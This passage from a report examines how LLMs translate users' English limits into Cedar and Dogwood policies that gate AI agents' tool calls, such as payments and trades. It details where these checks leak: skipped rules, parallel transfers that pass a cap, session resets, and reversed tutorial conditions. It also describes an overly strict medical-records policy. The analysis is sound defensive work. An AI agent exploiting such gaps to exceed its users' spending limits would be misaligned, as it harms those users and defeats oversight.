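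Retaking the questionnaire can also be a way around the rules. ESMA tells firms to guard against encouraging clients to update a profile just to make an unsuitable product appear suitable. A firm could require a waiting period before a higher risk class takes effect but apply a lower one immediately. The waiting period would also help if an agent could fill in the questionnaire for its user, because the user would have time to notice the change.

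EU law requires firms that promise periodic suitability assessments to review their recommendations at least once a year, and more often for some clients and products. An annual review would catch many changes, but a user who lost their job in February might wait until December for the next one.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The EU came close to changing its suitability rules. A provisional deal in December 2025 would have exempted advisers who recommended only diversified, simple and cheap products from assessing a client's knowledge and experience, according to A&O Shearman's *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement*. They would still have had to consider the client's finances and risk tolerance.

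The European Parliament rejected the deal in November 2026. EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), a note from the Parliament's research service, reports that members approved a separate law on product information sheets but the investor protection rules went back to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. A news agency report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte* says approval had seemed a formality, but members objected that the deal meant too much bureaucracy and too little protection. The existing suitability rules therefore remain in force.

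ESMA may still revise its guidelines. In March 2026, ESMA (2026) announced plans to make suitability assessments less complex, after asking firms and consumer groups what discouraged people from investing. It received 96 responses. According to ESMA's *Report on Call for Evidence On the retail investor journey* (2026), some industry respondents argue that suitability assessments reinforce people's fear of losses, while consumer groups blame high fees, products that are hard to compare and a lack of trust. A shorter questionnaire might bring in more investors, but the firm would have to guess more of each person's preferences.

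The UK left the EU before ESMA revised its guidelines, and the British regulator's handbook website carries the older version, ESMA's *Final Report Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2018). The larger British change concerns people who don't pay for advice. Under rules the Financial Conduct Authority finalised in December 2025, firms can offer "targeted support", which means suggesting a product or action designed for a group of people with similar circumstances, without fully assessing the individual. Someone with an unusual loss limit could therefore receive a suggestion that suits the group but not them.

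In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in automated advice. The proposal would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts, not just disclose them, when their technology put the firm's interests ahead of the client's. Such a rule might have covered the way Schwab set its cash holdings even if Schwab had described it honestly. Critics thought the proposal was so broad that it would also have discouraged useful software.

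### A reasonable process, without a fixed limit

Both American and European rules mainly concern how a firm reaches its decisions. The firm must collect enough information, have reasonable grounds for its advice, follow written procedures and keep records. MiFID II forbids a firm from recommending or making an investment when nothing suitable is available, but the firm itself judges what is suitable. If a suitable portfolio later loses 30% in a crash, the loss alone doesn't show that anyone broke the rules, even if the client said they couldn't afford to lose more than 10%.

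EU law's closest equivalent to a 10% loss limit requires a portfolio manager to tell an ordinary client when the portfolio has fallen by 10% since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10%. The manager doesn't have to sell anything. The period is usually three months, so the starting value resets each quarter. A portfolio that lost 9% in each of four quarters would be down about 31% after a year without triggering a notice.

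A firm can go further, as the Chinese robo-adviser did when it blocked clients from buying products above their risk class. For example, the firm could set a maximum percentage of stocks for each client and check every order against it, including orders from its own rebalancing software. Its records would then show whether the limit had held. The law would not normally require this, but if the firm advertised the limit and failed to enforce it, it could face a case like Wealthfront's.

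The settlements allowed both firms to keep their software unchanged. Wealthfront had to stop breaking the law, send the order to its clients and certify that it had done so, but the SEC did not order it to build the missing check. An accurate description of the software would have been enough. Schwab still keeps part of clients' portfolios in cash, and now discloses on its website that the robo-adviser will place this part in a deposit at Schwab's bank, depending on their risk profile, and that some alternatives pay more.

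## English rules translated into the Cedar policy language

A firm that checks every order against a client's limit needs that limit in code. Most clients can't write code, but an LLM can translate their English into it. Researchers have mostly tested such translation on access rules, which state who may do what in a computer system, such as which staff may issue payments. Software can compare two access rules on every possible request, so researchers can determine whether a translation is right without relying on their own judgment. Many of these tests use Cedar, the permission language behind AWS's service for agents.

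### How Cedar decides

Each rule in a Cedar policy permits or forbids something. A rule can name the principal (who is acting), the action and the resource (what they are acting on). It can also add conditions, which may use context such as the time of day. According to *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), the language refuses a request unless at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. The order of the rules makes no difference. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the same procedure for requests from AI agents.

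Cedar denies requests by default, so if the LLM leaves out a permit rule, Cedar blocks requests the user meant to allow. If the LLM leaves out a forbid rule, or a condition inside a permit rule, the agent can do more than the user wanted.

Cedar also lets developers write a schema, which lists the kinds of people, things and actions that may appear in rules, and the attributes of each. For example, a payment might have a payee and a whole-number amount. Cedar's validator checks the rules against the schema and reports misspelt names or comparisons between a number and a word. It can't check whether a valid rule matches what the user wanted.

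Validation matters because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error while it decides a request. Cedar's documentation calls this "skip-on-error". Suppose a rule forbids payments to anyone with a fraud score above 70. A new payee has no score, so the rule causes an error, Cedar skips it, and a permit rule lets the payment through. The validator would reject this rule because it doesn't first check whether a score exists. Adding that check gives "forbid the payment if the payee has a score and it is above 70", which passes validation but still lets new payees through. The safer version, "forbid the payment unless the payee has a score of 70 or less", also passes validation and blocks payments to payees without a score.

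### An exception in the wrong place

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, work through a company rule that is easy to mistranslate. A finance manager can make payments in business hours but at no other time. The invoice must have approval, except when the manager is on the corporate network. A natural translation gives the network exception a rule of its own. With shortened names, it looks like this:

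```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { principal.manager && context.businessHours && resource.approved };

permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { principal.manager && context.officeNetwork };
```

The policy is valid and reads well, but the second rule doesn't mention business hours. A manager on the corporate network can therefore pay an unapproved invoice at three in the morning. The exception was meant to lift only the need for approval, so it belongs inside the first rule:

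```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { principal.manager && context.businessHours
       && (context.officeNetwork || resource.approved) };
```

The symbol `||` means "or". Another repair keeps both of the original rules and adds a third, which overrides them outside business hours:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { context.businessHours };
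```

The table compares the faulty policy with the correct one for a request by a finance manager.

| Time and place | Invoice | Faulty policy | Correct policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business hours, corporate network | Approved or not | Allows | Allows |
| Business hours, elsewhere | Approved | Allows | Allows |
| Business hours, elsewhere | Not approved | Refuses | Refuses |
| Other hours, corporate network | Approved or not | Allows | Refuses |
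| Other hours, elsewhere | Approved or not | Refuses | Refuses |

Someone who tests the policy at their desk during the working day will see only the first three rows, where the policies agree.

### Comparing policies on every request

Cedar's symbolic compiler can find the fourth row without anyone thinking of it. It turns each policy into a logical formula. Let *m* mean that the person is a finance manager, *h* that it is business hours, *n* that they are on the corporate network and *a* that the invoice has approval. The faulty policy allows a payment when

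*F* = *m* ∧ ((*h* ∧ *a*) ∨ *n*)

and the correct one when

*C* = *m* ∧ *h* ∧ (*a* ∨ *n*),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". To find out whether the faulty policy allows anything that the correct one refuses, the compiler passes the formula *F* ∧ ¬*C* ("*F* and not *C*") to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If *h* is true, both policies reduce to *m* ∧ (*a* ∨ *n*) and can't differ. If *h* is false, *C* is false and *F* reduces to *m* ∧ *n*. The solver therefore returns a case like this one:

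```
who:      a finance manager
action:   issue a payment
context:  businessHours = false, officeNetwork = true
```

Such a case is called a counterexample. *SymCert* describes the software that converts the solver's answer back into a concrete Cedar request, with a proof that the conversion is correct. The opposite query, *C* ∧ ¬*F*, has no solution, so the faulty policy allows every request the correct one allows, and more.

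Together, these two queries determine whether the new policy is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or "incomparable", meaning that each allows something the other refuses. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a developer who splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three. The original rule let owners see all their photos and let everyone see public ones. One of the new rules forbids access to private photos, and because a forbid rule overrides every permit rule, owners can no longer open their own. The comparison tool reports that the new policy is less permissive, which the developer might not have noticed by reading the new rules.

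The solver's answer covers every amount, payee and time, whereas ordinary tests can try only some of them. According to Cutler and colleagues, the method is sound (it never misses a difference), complete (it never reports one that doesn't exist) and decidable (it can always reach an answer). Few programming languages allow this, but Cedar does because its designers left out features such as general loops. Comparisons in Cutler and colleagues' example applications took an average of 75 milliseconds. However, the compiler needs two formal policies to compare, and a user has only a sentence.

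### How AutoCedar builds something to compare with

AutoCedar, a system Vatsa and colleagues published in July 2026, builds a formal target from the English rules before an LLM writes the policy.

An LLM first proposes the vocabulary as schema atoms, each of which declares one thing that rules may refer to, such as an action or an invoice's status. A reviewer, who may be a person or another LLM, approves or rejects each atom, and AutoCedar assembles the approved ones into a schema. The "band members" mistake described earlier occurs at this step.

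The LLM then creates an intent map, which records what each sentence applies to. The finance rule allows a payment if there is an approved invoice or the person is on the corporate network. In either case, the person must be a finance manager and it must be business hours. The map also records whether the text lists every case in which a payment is allowed. If the text doesn't make this clear, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. The same question arises when a user writes "you can pay my rent and my electricity bill", which may or may not rule out paying the water bill.

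For each condition in the map, the LLM writes a condition atom, a short piece of Cedar that covers only one sentence. Software checks that the atom is valid, allows some requests but not all, and can't cause an error. The reviewer then sees the atom in plain English beside the original sentence.

AutoCedar calculates the target from the approved atoms without using an LLM. The target has floors, which are sets of requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. *L* is the set of all requests in the floors, *U* is the set of all requests within the ceilings, and a policy *P* passes when *L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*. The finance rule has two floors, *m* ∧ *h* ∧ *a* and *m* ∧ *h* ∧ *n*. If the list of routes is complete, the ceiling is the two floors combined, so *L* = *U* and only a policy equivalent to the correct one can pass. If the list is open, the ceiling applies only the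 restrictions, so a policy that also let managers make other payments during business hours would pass.

Finally, an LLM writes the whole policy and the symbolic compiler checks it against each floor and ceiling. If a check fails, AutoCedar sends the LLM a repair packet with the failed check, a counterexample if there is one, and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. For the faulty finance policy, the packet would include the out-of-hours request and the instruction to tighten. If the packet reported only the failure, the LLM might loosen a policy that already allows too much. By default, the LLM has 20 attempts, and if none passes every check, AutoCedar returns no policy.

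Vatsa and colleagues tested the repair packets on 100 tasks from CedarBench, their collection of 221 access-control tasks, each with a ready-made schema and plan (a full set of checks). Given one attempt and only the English and the schema, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 satisfied the plan in 85 tasks. It satisfied the plan in 94 with repeated attempts and the verifier's ordinary messages, and in all 100 with repair packets.

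### A proof against the wrong target

On CedarBench, the plan is correct by definition, but in the 200-policy test described at the start, AutoCedar had to build the plan itself. Its policies matched the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 for direct generation. It also completed 19 wrong policies, each of which satisfied the faulty plan AutoCedar had built for it. Both methods used the same model, GPT-6-Luna, and received the correct schema, so neither could fail because it lacked the right vocabulary.

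A plan for the finance rule could go wrong if the intent map applied the business-hours restriction only to approved invoices. The floor for the corporate network would then be *m* ∧ *n*, and every passing policy would have to let managers pay at night. The verifier would reject the correct policy and prompt the LLM to loosen it. Most of the 19 faulty plans had this kind of floor.

Having the LLM write the final policy can't correct such a plan and may be unnecessary. As Vatsa and colleagues point out, joining the floors produces a valid policy that satisfies any plan AutoCedar calculates. Accuracy therefore depends on the reviewed atoms and map, and it is still uncertain how well people would review them. In a small study, 14 participants preferred AutoCedar's code to directly generated code in 82 of 98 answers, but they compared finished policies and did not approve atoms.

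Vatsa and colleagues also used requirements documents from three existing systems, for course registration, academic conferences and health records. Both methods had to write their own schemas. Of 316 requests with known answers, AutoCedar's schemas could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation's schemas could express 253, and its policies decided 109 of those correctly. Its health records schema used categories so broad that it could express most requests but not the distinctions the rules depended on. The schema caused much more of the trouble in this test, which is closer to real use.

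### Valid code from stronger models

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a larger test. Their dataset, CedarInstruct, contains 5,800 scenarios in 44 domains, of which they reserved 375 for testing. To make each scenario, software combined rules from a hand-written template, GPT-5.5 described the result in English, and AutoCedar produced a schema, a plan and a policy that satisfied the plan. The tested models saw only the English description and the schema, and had one attempt.

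GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.9% of the scenarios but satisfied the whole plan in only 33.6%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 30.7%. A developer who accepted every policy that passed the validator would have accepted about two wrong policies for every right one, as judged by these plans.

Zhou and colleagues also trained two smaller open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, and the trained models did better than either frontier model.

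| Model | Valid Cedar | Whole plan satisfied | Failed checks against allowing too much | Failed checks against refusing too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% | 35.7% | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 12.4% |
| Trained 9B model | 99.2% | 46.9% | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| Trained 27B model | 99.7% | 48.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |

All four models allowed too much more often than they refused too much, which is the harder error for a user to notice.

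Scores for individual checks make policies look better than they are. On average, the two frontier models passed 71% and 73% of the checks in each scenario. The faulty finance policy would pass four of the five checks in its plan, since it lets managers do everything they should and never lets anyone else pay. It fails only the check on business hours, so it would still allow payments at night.

Most of the improvement came from training the models on 4,386 correct policies, which raised the 9B model to 42.9% and the 27B model to 46.4%. The next stage, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for policies that pass. But for about a third of the requirements, all eight of a model's attempts failed, so it had no success to learn from. The RAISE method shows the model a failed check and a counterexample and lets it try again. It then adjusts the model to make the successful policies more likely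 without the hint. With RAISE, the smaller model solved 15 more test scenarios and the larger model solved six more. Zhou and colleagues trained each model only once, so the second gain could easily be chance.

Feedback at the time of use helped far more than this last stage of training. After two rounds of feedback listing failed checks and counterexamples, the trained models satisfied 70.4% and 78.9% of the plans. They reached only 50.4% and 52.3% after a further attempt when they were told just that they had failed. But the detailed feedback comes from the plan, and a user with a correct plan would already have done most of the translation.

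### Why direct generation scored 66% in one test and 34% in another

GPT-6-Luna wrote the right policy directly in 66% of the AutoCedar cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in only 33.6% of cases in the RAISE test. A weaker model is unlikely to explain the drop, since Luna ran at medium effort and Astra at its maximum. The standard for a pass doesn't explain it either, because the RAISE test should have been easier if its plans were right. It required a policy only to satisfy a plan, which may leave some requests undecided, while the AutoCedar test required a policy to allow exactly the same requests as the reference.

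Much of the difference probably comes from the data. GPT-5.5 satisfied the plan in 85% of the 100 CedarBench tasks in one attempt, but in only 38% of the CedarInstruct scenarios, although it had helped build them. Nearly half of the CedarInstruct scenarios contain an exception or an override, like the finance rule, and these are easy to attach to the wrong condition.

The remaining difference may come from errors in the plans. In the AutoCedar test, a program translated structured specifications directly into the Cedar reference policies, so they did not depend on an LLM's interpretation. AutoCedar wrote the CedarInstruct plans itself, and an error in a plan can make a correct policy fail. In the AutoCedar test, 19 of 197 plans, nearly 10%, had errors that would do this. At the same rate, a perfect translator would score about 90% on CedarInstruct, so plan errors would explain only a small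 part of the gap.

The rate could be higher, though. For CedarInstruct, an LLM decided whether each requirement was a floor or a ceiling, whereas the AutoCedar version described above calculates the floors and ceilings. Zhou and colleagues kept a scenario if AutoCedar's policy satisfied AutoCedar's plan, but this check can't reveal a misreading that the policy and plan share. People and an LLM reviewed only a sample of the scenarios.

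Part of the trained models' lead may also come from having learned how AutoCedar interprets ambiguous English. But they also improved on CedarBench, whose tasks came from elsewhere, going from almost nothing before training to 43.4% and 52.5%. Zhou and colleagues didn't run the frontier models on that version of the tasks, so the comparison with those models is based only on CedarInstruct.

Another experiment suggests that the model's success depends heavily on knowing one organisation's habits. After its first stage of training, the 9B model solved 20 of 256 cases from a single invented company, and it solved 243 after training on 1,024 more examples from the same company. A large employer could perhaps collect that many checked rules, but a private user with a few sentences about money could not.

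A system can also check its own translations with ordinary tests. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that translated 389 statements into Rego, another policy language. Of these, 371 compiled, and 98.9% of the compiled policies passed tests of requests they should refuse, compared with 82.2% for requests they should allow. But the system derived the policies and the tests from the same reading of the English, so if it misread a sentence, a wrong policy could pass a wrong test. The refusal tests are also easy to pass, because a policy that refuses everything would pass them all.

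### A policy that blocked nearly every write

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, applied a similar method to agents that work with medical records. They started with an 88-rule English policy from another research team, which had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Gemini 3 Pro translated the policy into Cedar, Cedar's tools checked the code for errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether the code matched the English. Another LLM added constraints from the other team's software. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recordings of agents at work and counted how many runs the policy would have blocked.

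Some tasks only required the agent to look something up. In the rest, it tried to write to the records, for example to order a test. The results below are for those runs, across three versions of the agent's tools.

| Type of task | Runs with an attempted write | Runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary medical tasks | 259 | 253 (97.7%) |
| Tasks meant to provoke a violation | 99 | 99 (100%) |

Mondl and colleagues think the high block rates indicate that their policy covers more of the English text than the 23 hand-coded rules do. That is plausible, but a single rule forbidding all writes would have scored 100% in both rows. The block rates were also nearly the same for ordinary work and attempts at misuse.

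The argument for coverage is that the English policy is strict. It requires the agent to restate who the patient is and get explicit confirmation before it writes anything. The two Cedar rules for this requirement each triggered 416 times, more than any other rule. If the recorded agents skipped the confirmation, the refusals were correct. In live use, an agent could respond to a refusal by asking the doctor for confirmation and trying again, but a replay can't show this.

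The policy may be too restrictive, because nobody has shown that it lets a properly confirmed write through. The software has to recognise the confirmation in the conversation, and a mistake there would block legitimate work. Mondl and colleagues say they measured "enforcement coverage rather than agent utility", and they warn that developers may switch off protection that gets in the way too often. A fair test would count how many writes the policy refuses even though they comply with all 88 rules. Yu and colleagues measured both task success and violations in their airline experiment, and found that enforcement did not reduce task success.

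According to a comment in the published code, the researchers caught one rule that was too strict. The English policy forbids urgent orders unless the user asks for one, but an earlier Cedar rule blocked them even when the user asked.

The policy could also be over-permissive in places. It begins with a rule that permits everything, followed by specific prohibitions, which removes Cedar's denial by default. If the translation missed a requirement, actions that violate it are allowed. The two confirmation rules also treat missing information in opposite ways. The first blocks a write unless the record of the conversation shows a confirmation, while the second blocks it only if the record shows that there was none. When the record is absent, the first rule still blocks the write, but a policy with only the second would allow it.

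The translation also had to replace some vague wording with numbers. Under the English policy, the agent should retrieve only what it needs, and the Cedar rule forbids requests for more than 50 records at once. According to the code's comments, the hand-coded version had no such limit, and the researchers chose 50 because legitimate requests are usually for 10 or fewer. The limit may be sensible, but it isn't in the English policy.

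### From access rules to personal limits

Someone has to decide what "keep it low risk" means, just as with "only what it needs", and the tests on access rules mostly avoid such wording. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote CedarInstruct's requirements by starting from conditions that Cedar can already express, such as a person's role or an amount above a threshold. The finance policy relies on a yes-or-no fact, `businessHours`, which the company's software supplies. Someone still has to decide whether Saturday morning counts, but they do so outside the policy, where the verifier can't check it. Similarly, a personal policy could permit any purchase for which `lowRisk` is true. The translation would be correct, but whoever programmed `lowRisk` would have decided which purchases count as low risk.

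These tests also leave out many financial limits. Zhou and colleagues excluded rules that depend on past events or totals, such as "500 a month". Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so another program must supply any running total. A loss limit would first have to be converted into an exposure limit, for the reasons given earlier. The financial limits closest to the rules tested are simple ones about a single action, such as "only pay people I've paid before" or "no purchase above 100".

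Such rules may be easier to translate than the ones in the tests. The average CedarInstruct plan has between seven and eight checks, and most of the difficulty comes from how conditions interact. A user with one or two conditions gives the LLM fewer chances to misplace an exception. But ordinary users also leave more unsaid, so neither 66% nor 34% is a good estimate of how often an LLM would get their limits right. Some researchers instead try to statistically bound the translation's error rate.

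The counterexample is probably the most useful thing to carry over. Suppose two LLMs separately translate "no purchase above 100", and one compares the item's price with 100 while the other compares the total including delivery. The symbolic compiler would find that the policies differ and might return, as a counterexample, an item at 95 with delivery at 10. The agent could then ask, "Should I buy something for 95 if delivery brings it to 105?" The user can answer without reading code, and nobody has to anticipate the ambiguity.

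This method can't find a mistake that appears in both translations, and two models trained on similar text may well make some of the same mistakes. It also needs a schema that records delivery charges, because otherwise neither policy could refer to them.

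## A spending cap written in the Dogwood policy language

Suppose a user tells an agent, "no more than 5,000 in transfers", and the agent then tries to send 2,000 to the same payee three times. The first two transfers should go through and the third should fail. A Cedar policy can't do this by itself, because it evaluates each request separately and the three requests are identical.

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source policy language that accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds rules about past actions. AWS supports Dogwood in AgentCore Policy, its service that checks an agent's tool calls at a gateway outside the agent.

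### Adding up past requests

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the service keeps a history of events for each session. A session is a series of calls that share an ID. A Dogwood rule can require that something happened within a time window, or that a condition has held since an earlier event. It can also count events or add up their amounts. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Dogwood's interpreter evaluates these conditions against the history, then passes the result to Cedar as an extra fact about the current request.

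Each action can produce three kinds of event. The gateway records a `request` when it authorises a call, a `response` when the tool succeeds, and an `error` when the gateway denies the call or the tool fails. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses these events in a budget rule for transfers. Here it is with shortened names and added comments:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
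when temporal {
  exists (total: Long).                        // a whole number, "total"
    (sum amt for (amt: Long), (t: Timepoint).  // that adds up the amounts
      where (formerly within 5m (              // from the last five minutes
        Action::"transfer_funds"::request      // of authorised transfers
          { input.amount: amt } && tp(t)))
    ) == total
    && total >= 3000                           // refuse at 3,000 or more
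};
```

The variable `t` marks the time of each transfer, so two transfers of the same amount count separately. The sum includes the transfer the agent is requesting. Since Dogwood denies everything by default, the developer also needs a rule that permits transfers in general.

### Three transfers at once

AWS illustrated the choice of event with a cap of 5,000 and three transfers of 2,000 that arrive together, before any has settled. The table compares a rule that adds up `response` events with one that adds up `request` events.

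| Transfer | Sum of completed transfers | Sum of requested transfers |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 | 0, allowed | 2,000, allowed |
| Second 2,000 | 0, allowed | 4,000, allowed |
| Third 2,000 | 0, allowed | 6,000, denied |
| Money sent | 6,000 | 4,000 |

This is the same fault as in the earlier example of two payments of 300, but here one word in the policy causes it. Both versions are valid code. Checking the requests one at a time doesn't help, because the gateway can finish all three checks before the bank completes the first transfer.

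Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. Suppose the developer's rule adds the new amount to the total of completed transfers and compares the sum with 5,000. If a tester makes three transfers and waits for each to finish, the rule correctly blocks the third. It fails only when the transfers overlap, which agents often cause by making several tool calls in parallel.

### The budget example and the user's intention

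A developer who wanted to enforce "no more than 5,000 in transfers" might copy the budget example and change the number. The resulting policy would differ in at least four ways from what most users mean by that limit.

The smallest difference is the symbol `>=`. In AWS's example, an agent that makes transfers of 1,000 can complete two, and the rule refuses the third because it would bring the total to exactly 3,000. AWS describes this behaviour correctly, but someone who says "no more than 3,000" would accept a total of 3,000, so a rule that matches their words would use `>`. A mistake in the units matters much more. If the developer writes a 5,000-dollar cap as 5,000 but the transfer tool records amounts in cents, the rule stops the agent at 50 dollars. If the developer writes the cap in cents, as 500,000, but the tool uses dollars, the agent can send 500,000 dollars.

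A transfer that the gateway authorises still counts towards the cap if the bank then rejects it. Suppose the agent tries to send 3,000, but the payee's account is closed. When it tries again with the right account number, the total is 6,000 and the rule blocks the transfer, although no money has left the user's account. The user presumably meant the cap to cover only money sent or still on its way. Banks handle this by reserving money for a pending payment and releasing it if the payment fails. Counting every authorised request is too restrictive, but it is safer than ignoring transfers in progress.

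AWS's documents conflict on whether transfers that the gateway refuses also count. In the developer guide, a refusal is recorded as an `error`, so a sum of `request` events should leave it out. However, AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes such a sum as including every attempt, even denied ones. Suppose the agent has sent 4,000, is refused a transfer of 2,000, and then tries to send 1,000. Under the guide's description, the total is exactly 5,000, which a rule with `>` allows. Under the other description, it is 7,000, so one oversized request blocks smaller ones that the user would accept. A developer would have to test which description is right.

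The five-minute window makes a larger difference, because an agent could send 2,999 every five minutes and move about 860,000 in a day without breaking the 3,000 rule. The user didn't give a period and might mean a day, a month or the whole task. AgentCore's longest window is 24 hours, so it can't enforce a monthly cap this way. A 24-hour window also differs from a calendar day because the limit doesn't reset at midnight, much as 30 days differed from a calendar month in the first example. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add windows tied to the clock.

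Finally, the total covers only one session. The program that calls the gateway supplies the session ID, and a new ID starts a new total. If the agent handles the user's bills in one session and their savings in another, it can send up to the cap in each. A user who names a sum almost certainly means it to cover the whole account, across all sessions. AWS warns that its similar limit on the number of calls is not a security control against determined callers, because they can reset the count.

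AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible, because each can handle only one authorisation request at a time. Narrow sessions may help an agent work faster, but they make a session total even less useful as a limit on the account.

Changing a temporal policy also ends the active sessions and clears their history. Suppose the agent has sent 4,500 under a cap of 5,000, and a nervous user lowers the cap to 3,000. Before the change, the agent could have sent another 500. In its new session it can send another 3,000, for a total of 7,500. To enforce a limit on the account, the developer needs a running total that isn't cleared by these changes, kept by the bank or in a separate database.

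### Code that contradicts its own description

AWS's tutorial on temporal policies shows how easily even experts can write a cap incorrectly. In its example, a private bank's agent may make no more than $60,000 of trades per session. As printed, the rule adds up the costs attached to requests for market prices instead of the costs of the trades.

The rule is also a `permit`, and in Dogwood, as in Cedar, one matching permit rule is enough to allow an action unless a forbid rule applies. Another rule in the tutorial permits any trade if the agent has looked up a price in the last 30 seconds. That rule would therefore allow a trade that takes the total to $67,000, although the tutorial's table of expected results lists the trade as denied. The cap needs to be a `forbid` rule, like the budget example in the developer guide.

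The agent must also stop trading after 15 minutes without contact from the human adviser. The printed code does the reverse, permitting trades *unless* the adviser has been in contact in the last 15 minutes. Together, the printed rules would let an unattended agent trade without limit.

These are probably editing mistakes in a blog post, and they don't show how often real policies contain such errors. But automatic checks would catch only some of them. A compiler would reject another rule in the tutorial, which has an extra bracket. A check against the list of tools would catch the faulty sum if looking up a price doesn't involve a cost. Neither would catch the reversed condition about the adviser, because that rule is valid.

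### The cost of remembering

According to InfoQ, Cedar's formal analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. If Cedar's symbolic comparison worked on running totals, it could help with mistakes like these by comparing `>= 3000` with `> 3000` and returning a transfer that brings the total to exactly 3,000, where the two conditions differ. Developers who write rules that depend on history have to find more of these differences themselves, by reading the code and testing it.

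AWS has since restored some automated analysis. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes an AWS preview service in which an LLM drafts the rules and software uses mathematical logic to find conflicts between them and ways the agent could reach things it shouldn't. Teams can also see which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked, which could help a user notice a cap that is too strict.

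According to the analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools, and rules can depend on earlier events. Some checks end without an answer, and Dickson says the mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. It is unclear whether Greenlight can compare two running totals as thoroughly as Cedar's tools compare two ordinary conditions.

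Rules that depend on past events also need an accurate record of them. If a transfer is missing from the record, the total is too low and the rule allows too much spending. InfoQ lists what an organisation would need to run Dogwood itself, including trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers. AgentCore keeps the record for its own customers, but the record covers only calls that pass through the gateway, so payments the agent makes in a web browser don't count towards the total.

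### Writing the cap from English

AgentCore's tool for converting English to Cedar became generally available in March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The tool can now also produce Dogwood. It first splits the text into separate rules, then sets aside any that Dogwood can't express. An LLM translates the rest using a list of the agent's tools and the information each tool accepts and returns. A compiler then checks that the code is well-formed and that every name in it exists. If it finds an error, AgentCore's tool retries the translation, up to a fixed number of times.

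The compiler doesn't check whether the rule matches the user's intention. AWS says this and tells the document's owner to compare each rule with the sentence it came from, but many users can't tell what `request` implies in a line of code. A developer can also run a policy in a mode that records its decisions without blocking anything. This would reveal a cap that refuses ordinary payments, but not one that fails only in rare circumstances.

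In one of AWS's examples, a bank wants to block any transfer that would bring the total over the past 12 hours above $50,000. The tool correctly uses `> 50000` and adds up requests. AWS acknowledges that the English doesn't specify whether failed transfers count, so the tool had to choose. AWS advises policy writers to specify whether they mean attempts or outcomes, what period a rule covers, and which person or account it applies to. "No more than 5,000 in transfers" specifies none of these. A more complete rule would be "In any 24 hours, the transfers from my current account that have succeeded or are still pending must not total more than 5,000."

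Such precision can also make the tool more likely to detect that it can't enforce a rule. AWS gives the example of a limit of ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions, which the tool should set aside. It should also set aside "Always act in the customer's best financial interest", and probably "keep it low risk". But nothing in the user's short sentence about 5,000 indicates that the limit should cover every session. The tool could easily produce a valid cap for each session, and the user would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

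### Agent-C and rules about order

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a research system that also enforces rules about an agent's history. Its language has five basic forms. `Before` requires an earlier action, `After` requires a later one, and `Seq` requires two actions in order. `Forall` applies a condition to every use of a tool, while `Exists` requires at least one use that meets a condition. For example, a shop's agent must identify a customer before it opens their order. A simplified version of the rule is:

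```
before(
  get_order_details(order_id = o), True,   // before opening any order o
  f: find_user_id_by_email(email = .*),    // the agent must look up a user
  state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f)  // who is the owner of that order
)
```

When the LLM proposes an action, Agent-C adds it to the record of the agent's actions so far. A solver then checks whether the agent could still comply with all the rules from that point. If not, Agent-C rejects the action before it happens and has the LLM try again. With open models, it can go back to an earlier point in the model's output, while with commercial models it has to request a new response. An `After` rule is harder to enforce because Agent-C can't make the LLM take the required action. If the agent tries to finish without taking it, Agent-C ends the session with an error.

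The five forms don't include a running total, but the `state` function can read the tools' own records. A developer could perhaps use it to look up how much has left the account this month, a total that would cover every session. However, Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes those records while the agent works. A direct debit or a second agent could break that assumption, and the problem of simultaneous transfers would return.

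Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. The table covers the 115 ordinary shop tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Model | Followed the rules without Agent-C | Followed the rules with Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 100% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
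| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |

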